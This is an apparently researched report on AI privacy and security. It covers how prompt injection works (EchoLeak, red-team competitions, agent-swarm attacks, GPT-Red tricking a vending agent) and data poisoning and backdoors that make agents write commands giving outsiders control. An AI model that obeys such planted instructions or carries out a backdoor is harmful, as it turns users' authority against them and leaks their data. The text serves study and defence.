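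The study compared black-box access with a grey-box setting, which here meant that the attacker also knew the fine-tuning method and the dataset's size, and had similar conversations to train comparison models on.

The answer depended heavily on whether the model had been trained to predict the whole conversation or only the doctor's replies. The table gives the average error over the three percentages, in percentage points.

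| Model | Whole conversation, black-box | Whole conversation, grey-box | Replies only, black-box | Replies only, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

An attacker who always guessed 50 per cent would have an average error of 13.3 points. Black-box access gave no useful improvement on that for models trained only on replies, while the extra knowledge in the grey-box attack helped with two of the three. For models trained on whole conversations, black-box access was enough, and the grey-box attack did slightly worse. The difference is probably because patients tend to reveal their sex in their own messages. With Llama 3, 500 generated texts brought the error below two points, so only a very strict limit on queries would prevent this.

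A company that fine-tunes a model could reduce the risk by training only on the replies, if that suits its product. Huang and colleagues also suggest training on a subset of the records whose overall make-up resembles public statistics, though this leaves less data to train on. Differential privacy is not designed to protect secrets that many records share.

### Facts about the person typing

Attribute inference needs only query access and a sample of someone's writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, sex, income and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, judged against the answers of human readers who had studied the same profiles with more information. The score therefore measures agreement with careful readers more than with verified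 facts.

A person might give away her city by complaining about a tram line and her age by mentioning the year she left school. Providers can't prevent this by cleaning their training data, because the model needs only general knowledge of trams and schools. Removing names and addresses from the comments didn't prevent it either. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models can probably do better. The main change is that such inference now takes less time and money. A stranger could always have read someone's comments closely, but would rarely have done so for thousands of people.

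### Removing duplicates

The easiest defence against extraction is to delete repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality.

Deduplication works less well for famous texts. Deleting extra copies of a novel leaves the reviews, fan sites and study guides that quote it, each in a slightly different form. Liu and colleagues found that their models' coverage of a book rose with its number of ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). Some private facts also appear in many documents. And a large model can memorise a document that appears only once, as a few of the GPT-2 passages had shown.

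### Filters on the output

A provider can also compare each answer with an index of protected text and block any long match. Google does something like this. In both studies of books, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped to avoid recitation. In the fine-tuning study, the notice named the book. Liu and colleagues concluded that Google must keep copies of these books for its filter, though an index of short fragments might be enough. A user who sees a book named in such a notice also learns that it is in the index, which is close to what membership inference is meant to reveal.

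The filter didn't stop Ahmed and colleagues from recovering three-quarters of a novel from Gemini. Even a filter that caught every exact copy would miss paraphrases, which can reveal the same secret. Suppose the surveyors' training data contains the sentence "Mrs Hale of 14 Mill Lane had the dry rot in her cellar treated in March 2021". Such a filter would block that sentence but allow "The Hale house on Mill Lane had a fungus problem below ground, dealt with in spring 2021", which discloses nearly the same facts.

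In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training data, but the model still leaked the data in altered form. Copyright law is not limited to exact copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that nobody can extract word for word.

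A provider can set the filter to catch near matches as well as exact ones, which should stop an answer that changes only a few words. To catch a full paraphrase, the filter would have to identify the underlying fact and determine whether it was secret. That depends on context, because a statement such as "The house had dry rot" can be confidential in one conversation and harmless in another.

### Training with differential privacy

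Differentially private training limits what the model can learn from any one piece of text in the first place. In ordinary training, each example in a batch of *B* examples produces a gradient *g*ᵢ, the change in the weights that would reduce the model's error on that example, and the program averages them. The private version caps the size of each gradient at *C* and adds random noise:

average = (1/*B*) · (Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise).

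The cap stops one unusual example from having a large effect, and the noise hides what remains. The model still learns patterns shared by many examples because their gradients add up. Very large batches reduce the noise relative to the combined gradients, which is one reason private training takes more computing power. Google Research's *VaultGemma* adds that the noise makes training less stable.

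The model in this announcement has 1 billion parameters and, at its release in 2025, was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a negligible allowance for failure. Under this guarantee, a membership test that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unseen sequences could correctly identify at most about 0.74 per cent of the training sequences. The table shows how much performance was lost, using percentage scores on standard tests.

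| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, without privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but the largest relative loss is in general knowledge. This is to be expected, because the training program treats an obscure fact that appears in one or two documents much as it treats a private one.

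A company could instead add privacy protection only during fine-tuning, which is cheaper. That would protect the surveyors' reports but not anything the model had memorised in pre-training.

In tests on about a million training samples, VaultGemma reproduced none, exactly or approximately, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this evaluation probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee is also weaker for repeated text, because it treats each copy of a document as a separate item and the training mixture could include up to seven copies. Seven copies have a combined ε of up to 14, which would allow an outcome to be about 1.2 million times as likely with the document in the training data as without it.

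## Instructions hidden in what a model reads, 2022 to 2026

Extracting training data from a commercial model requires sending it queries. The surveyors' clients can't query the firm's assistant, but a sentence in a contract it reads may still change what it does.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. It gives people with no permissions on a system some influence over it, which they can use to gain access to data.

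### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate English text into French. If the text contained an instruction to write something else, GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" because it resembled SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

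A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data through separate inputs. One OpenAI model already had two such fields, but it still followed instructions in the data field. By April 2023 he thought a real separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were built.

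*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection misleads security staff into expecting a similar cure. A database engine handles commands and stored values by different means, so its designers can keep them apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. A provider can mark where a document begins and ends, and train the model to give less weight to instructions between the marks. But the marks are tokens too, and the training only makes the model more likely to treat them as intended. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way careful programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

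A perfect separation might not suit the surveyors, because they want documents to influence their assistant. A surveyor who tells the assistant to deal with the morning's post probably wants it to act on a client's email asking for the revised report to go to a new address. The same request from a stranger could be an attempt to steal the report. Whether the assistant should obey depends on who wrote the request and what the surveyor intended, and the assistant may not be able to tell either from the wording.

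### The user and the outside author

Goodside's examples worked no matter who had written the text, and people at first used the new name, prompt injection, for any such trick. Researchers now usually distinguish jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model directly to get something its designer meant to prevent. Indirect prompt injection is manipulation by an outside author through a document, web page or email, and the user is normally the victim.

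The difference matters for access control. A provider can close the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but this doesn't work against an outside author, who has no account. However, the outside author usually learns nothing about what happened to the text, while a user sees the model's reply and can try again.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. Text on the page could affect the assistant even if the user couldn't see it. They also tested code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. They found that an outside author might make an assistant collect a user's personal details, recommend fraudulent websites, misreport what a document says or stop working. Their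 demonstrations showed that these things could happen, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

They also noted that injection takes less skill and money than most earlier attacks on machine learning. The spammers who corrupted a filter's training data had to send many messages and wait for the filter to retrain, whereas an injection can work the first time a model reads it.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker outside the organisation who could not query Copilot or access any of its files, and could only send an employee an email.

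The employee would later ask Copilot a question about work. If Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, instructions in the email could make it send confidential material from those documents to a server the attacker controlled, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had installed a detector for injected instructions and two further safeguards against data leaving through Copilot's answers, and the attack got past all three.

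The attacker had only resource control at the start but was able to read company files. The file permissions worked as intended, since Copilot opened only files the employee was entitled to open. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it used the employee's authority on the attacker's behalf.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not need to install anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral point out that this makes Copilot safer but less useful, because some of those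 emails contain information the employee needs.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral understate these earlier cases when they call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a product in commercial use and say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. EchoLeak has no known victim, because researchers carried it out. It is strong evidence that one email could extract data from a widely used assistant, but it doesn't show how often criminals do this. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

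### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers proposed many defences after 2022, and most reported that almost no attacks got through. But they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence, change the attack and try again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the share of test cases in which the adaptive attacks succeeded.

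| Type of defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% for two defences against injection, and up to 98% for one against jailbreaks |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | 96% and 100% for two defences against injection, and 100% for one against jailbreaks |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to screen what goes in or comes out | Above 90% for three defences, 71% for the fourth |
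| Hidden test | Checks whether a text disrupts a task the attacker does not know about | 100% for one defence, 95% for the other |

The two prompting defences had let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2 per cent. The earlier tests had therefore measured how well a defence blocked attacks that its designers could already look up.

Filters failed because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages and did not openly try to override anything, a problem the surveyors' post also illustrates. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers with little effort.

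The study gave attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, against the filters, access to the detector's confidence score, which an outside author normally can't see. Attackers who knew exactly how one of the hidden tests worked beat it in 95 per cent of cases, but those who knew nothing about it still beat it in 76 per cent.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

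Nasr and colleagues tested defences that researchers had added to existing models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition that tested the models themselves. The security company Gray Swan ran it with a $40,000 prize fund and sponsorship from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

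Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a code file or part of a web page. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking a user's inbox mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

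The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, May 2025). The result doesn't contradict that claim, because Google was comparing Gemini 2.5 with its own earlier models.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across all 13 models, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded a little over half as often. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

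Dziemian and colleagues then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the data, highlights the same pattern. A firm that switches to a cheaper, weaker model may therefore become vulnerable to attacks developed against a stronger one.

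The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the surveyors would have to guess which tools the assistant had. But Dziemian and colleagues limited each attack to one turn, so they did not test attackers who build up to a request over several messages.

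### AI attackers against the models of late 2026

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people had nearly stopped working on the strongest models. When Google tried attacks from Gray Swan's competition on its recent Gemini models, fewer than 1 per cent succeeded, and some Claude models resisted attacks equally well. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents write the attacks instead, to test whether the problem was solved.

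Seven models were tested on 100 scenarios. The attacking agents could query the model up to 320 times per scenario, and the model "resisted" a scenario if no query produced a successful attack. The table gives the results against the strongest attacker, which was itself a copy of Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
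| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than the others, but the attackers still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The results depended heavily on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. A company that had tested it only against those models might have concluded that it was secure.

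Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacking agents could read the target model's chain of thought. Argon's resistance to one of the weaker attackers fell from 100 to 92 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Providers that withhold a model's reasoning to protect it from competitors therefore also make the model somewhat harder to manipulate.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the hidden instructions. An agent booking a tutoring session might encounter an unrelated instruction to record somebody's blood pressure. A model trained to spot theft could refuse a harmful instruction because of the harm, even if it didn't take into account where the instruction came from. Harmless goals test only whether the model takes the source into account. The table therefore can't be read as a rate of successful theft, since a model might obey a pointless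 instruction and still refuse a dangerous one.

The researchers had also switched off the filters that Google runs around its models. In a smaller test with the filters on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 queries per scenario. That is a far better result than the model's 1 per cent in the table, but the attacker was weaker and had a smaller budget, and the scenarios came from an older test, so the filters may account for only part of the difference.

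### Why the rates do not compare

The three studies counted different things, so their headline figures only seem to contradict each other. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the October 2025 study, at most 8.5 per cent of the time in the competition, and in 34 per cent of scenarios against the best model in DeepMind's tests.

| Study | Attacker | Goal | What the rate counts |
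|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive software and people, with a large budget | Set by each defence's own test | Test cases in which the attack succeeded |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 members of the public | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | Single attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues | A team of AI agents | A harmless action unrelated to the task | Scenarios that withstood 150 or 320 queries |

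Whether success is counted per attempt or over a series of attempts makes the largest difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.5 per cent, an attacker would have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 320 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can't convert one study's figures into another's. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a different Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, ten attempts in 33.6 per cent and a hundred in 63 per cent. The formula predicts 99 per cent for a hundred attempts. The attacks probably succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others.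 The success rate for a single attempt was also about nine times as high as the same model's rate in the public competition, because the attacks were stronger.

The competition's results also change when measured by scenario. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so it resisted 65 per cent of them, after an average of about 320 attempts on each. Gemini 4 Argon scored almost exactly the same in DeepMind's tests, after almost the same number of attempts. These scores don't show that the two models are equally secure. Opus 4.5 faced people who spread their efforts unevenly and had to cause real harm without being noticed, while Argon faced a much stronger attacker with an easier goal. Ranking the models would require testing both against the same attacker, with the same goals and budget.

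All three studies also gave attackers feedback on their attempts, which an outside author seldom gets. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker can sometimes practise on a simulation of the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker, a model called GPT-Red, practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to reduce an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

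### Whether training is working

The case for optimism is that attacks have become much harder. In 2022 a single sentence could redirect GPT-3, and four years later skilled people often fail after hundreds of tries. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but noted that image classifiers had become more robust when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI has done something similar with language models. It trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, so that each side had to improve as the other did, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

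The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One kind of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time now worked less than 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer merely by refusing more, and found its other abilities unaffected. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

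The 0.05 per cent figure is for direct injections, which usually means text the user types, and it measures resistance to the attacker whose work was used to train the model. For indirect injections in web browsing and developer tools, OpenAI reported accuracy above 97 per cent on several of its tests, which is good but could still mean a failure rate much higher than 0.05 per cent.

In a public challenge run outside the AI companies, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it reveal the secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against disclosing the file or obeying emails. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and none had succeeded. He took this as a sign that the companies' training was making injection much harder.

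If all 6,000 attempts had been independent, the result would imply with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 such attempts succeed. That bound is useful for a mailbox that receives similar email from similar people, but, as Willison warned, the failures offer no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach.

In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026), who organised the test, acknowledged after the first 4,000 emails that most of the attacks had been single messages rather than parts of a longer exchange. He thought that a patient attacker who traded twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent twenty variations at once. Attackers had little chance to have such an exchange, because the agent did not answer every email and began to skip some as likely attacks. After about 500 emails, the agent noted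 in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, a warning that an assistant would not get when reading one hostile email among a hundred genuine ones.

The same model, Opus 4.6, did much worse when it controlled a computer through the screen. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests found that attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 57.1 per cent of these cases with safeguards on, and in 78.6 per cent without them. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts. Either the coding result or the email challenge, taken alone, would have made it seem nearly immune.

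People's failure to break a model may also reflect their own limits more than the model's security. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 per cent of cases, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent. GPT-Red is not available to the public, but Kurakin and colleagues found that models became better attackers as they improved generally, without special training.

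More training data does not necessarily help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz suggests that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. The competition's data had some of this repetition, including a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

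The companies do not claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem is not one to solve and move on from. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

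Training has clearly reduced the share of attacks that succeed, which is a real improvement for a firm that mostly receives clumsy ones. A determined attacker, however, may only need to try more times. Willison still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. David C recommends designs that limit what a manipulated system can do, and adds that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

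## Influence through training data, 2023 to 2026

A hidden instruction in a client's email affects the surveyors' assistant only while the email is in the model's input. Text that an AI company uses for training can affect everyone who uses the model afterwards. Data poisoning means planting training examples to change what a model learns. It is a causative attack, like sending messages that a spam filter will learn from, and the attacker doesn't need an account.

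### How a comment becomes training data

Suppose a homeowner writes a comment under a local newspaper's article about damp. Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies, may collect the article. An AI developer that downloads the copies converts them to plain text, removes duplicates, and filters out pages that are too short, repetitive, in the wrong language or poorly written. The rest can go into pre-training. The homeowner has never dealt with the developer, whose staff will almost certainly never read the comment.

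Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment gets this far. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with test comments in their own copies, and ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. For a randomly chosen page, the chance of success is the product of three numbers:

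0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the test comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters. An outsider would therefore succeed about once in 750 attempts. The true rate may be lower, because some sites block automated posting, which a stored copy of a page does not show. Commercial developers' crawlers and filters may also differ from the public ones. Advertisements, which outsiders can also place on other people's pages, did not get through, because a page's plain text does not include them.

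### From poisoned classifiers to web-scale datasets

Researchers knew long before 2023 that a few bad training examples could damage a model. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published attacks on support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier. Most of the early attacks made a classifier worse at everything, which its owner would soon notice. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor. Their image classifiers worked normally on ordinary pictures but gave the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contained a certain mark, called the trigger. Some later backdoors survived further training on clean data.

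Most of this research assumed that the attacker could already add examples to the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who downloads one gets whatever is at those addresses at the time. They estimated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets, each with more than 400 million images. They also estimated that an outsider could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, because a snapshot preserves an edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

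Carlini and colleagues did not alter any dataset or article. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already exploited the first weakness, and found none.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned text in a training dataset changes the finished model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then used clean data to train the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviours. Three of these were still measurable after this clean training: producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive the safety training.

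The researchers thought an outsider could plausibly reach 0.1 per cent. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the dataset they used, and 6.5 per cent of that is nearly 0.3 per cent. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues. A fixed share also amounts to more text as datasets grow, since 0.1 per cent of every trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

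### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. In the main comparison, they gave larger models proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens.

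| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. If this holds for even larger models, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because an outsider has more places to plant the same number of documents.

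The planted behaviour was limited to producing gibberish when the trigger appeared. This could make a model useless for a particular task, but it would not give an outsider any information or any control over what the model did instead. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They tested these models before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic later training.

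In a smaller experiment, the researchers planted a different backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. But this fine-tuning targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, which a real developer would not know.

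### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous behaviour in agents that operate a computer by writing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions and computer commands, trained them on people's preferences for safe answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward them for completing command-line tasks. None of this later training was poisoned. They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts for each of two types of trigger, running each prompt 32 times. The table gives averages over three training runs.

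| Parameters | Trigger type A, any of 32 tries | Trigger type A, single try | Trigger type B, any of 32 tries | Trigger type B, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 columns count a prompt as a success if the agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because many people use a deployed agent many times, and an attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is a better guide to the risk for one user giving one instruction. With type B, the successes were concentrated in relatively few prompts. Only 10.5 per cent of prompts produced the command at least once, compared with the roughly 44 per cent expected if every try had the same independent 1.8 per cent chance.

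The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For type A in the largest model, the any-of-32 rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after all three stages. But the result depended on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. The table shows the more effective of two approaches, and the other reached at most 3.2 per cent by the end of training.

### What an outsider would have to do

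Hu and colleagues' main agent backdoor experiment used far more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' earlier work with 250 documents. The poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so 100 million tokens is about 500,000 documents.

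Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the backdoor never appeared in the finished agents. With 2,500 documents, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4 per cent of type B prompts, and in 0.07 per cent of single tries. With 50,000 documents, the 32-try rate was slightly lower, at 0.8 per cent. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and a smaller set of clean text. Each of these percentages comes from a single run, and they vary too much to show how many documents an attacker would need.

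Graf and colleagues calculate that an outsider would have to try posting comments on 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. At their estimated success rate, 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million attempts. Even the estimate for 250 documents is probably too low, because their test comments averaged 37.5 words and Souly and colleagues' documents were over 30 times as long. A lone commenter is therefore unlikely to plant a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. A well-funded organisation might have other ways to publish text in bulk, but these experiments do not show how much of it would get past a commercial developer's filters.

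### Larger models

The leading commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with each increase in size. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take much larger training runs.

In their main experiment, they also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent backdoor requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a fixed number would mean 100 million poisoned tokens, and a fixed share would mean 10 billion. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents was enough to make models produce gibberish, but the same may not be true of more complicated behaviour.

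Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company over a rival, again with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned models preferred the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did, whatever their size. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

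The two studies planted different behaviours, used different later training and overlapped only slightly in model size, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that one planted behaviour was stronger in larger models, but saw no clear pattern in the others. Developers have no good reason to assume that size will protect a model, but they can't reliably use the rise from 13 to 93 per cent to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger. Many developers finish pre-training with a stage that favours high-quality text, and nobody knows how that would affect such a backdoor.

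### Why ordinary tests missed the backdoor

Hu and colleagues also ran the sort of tests developers use to measure a model's abilities. On five standard benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. On 300 command-writing tasks, the finished poisoned agents gave exactly the expected command 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the unpoisoned agent. A developer would have had no reason to suspect poisoning from these scores.

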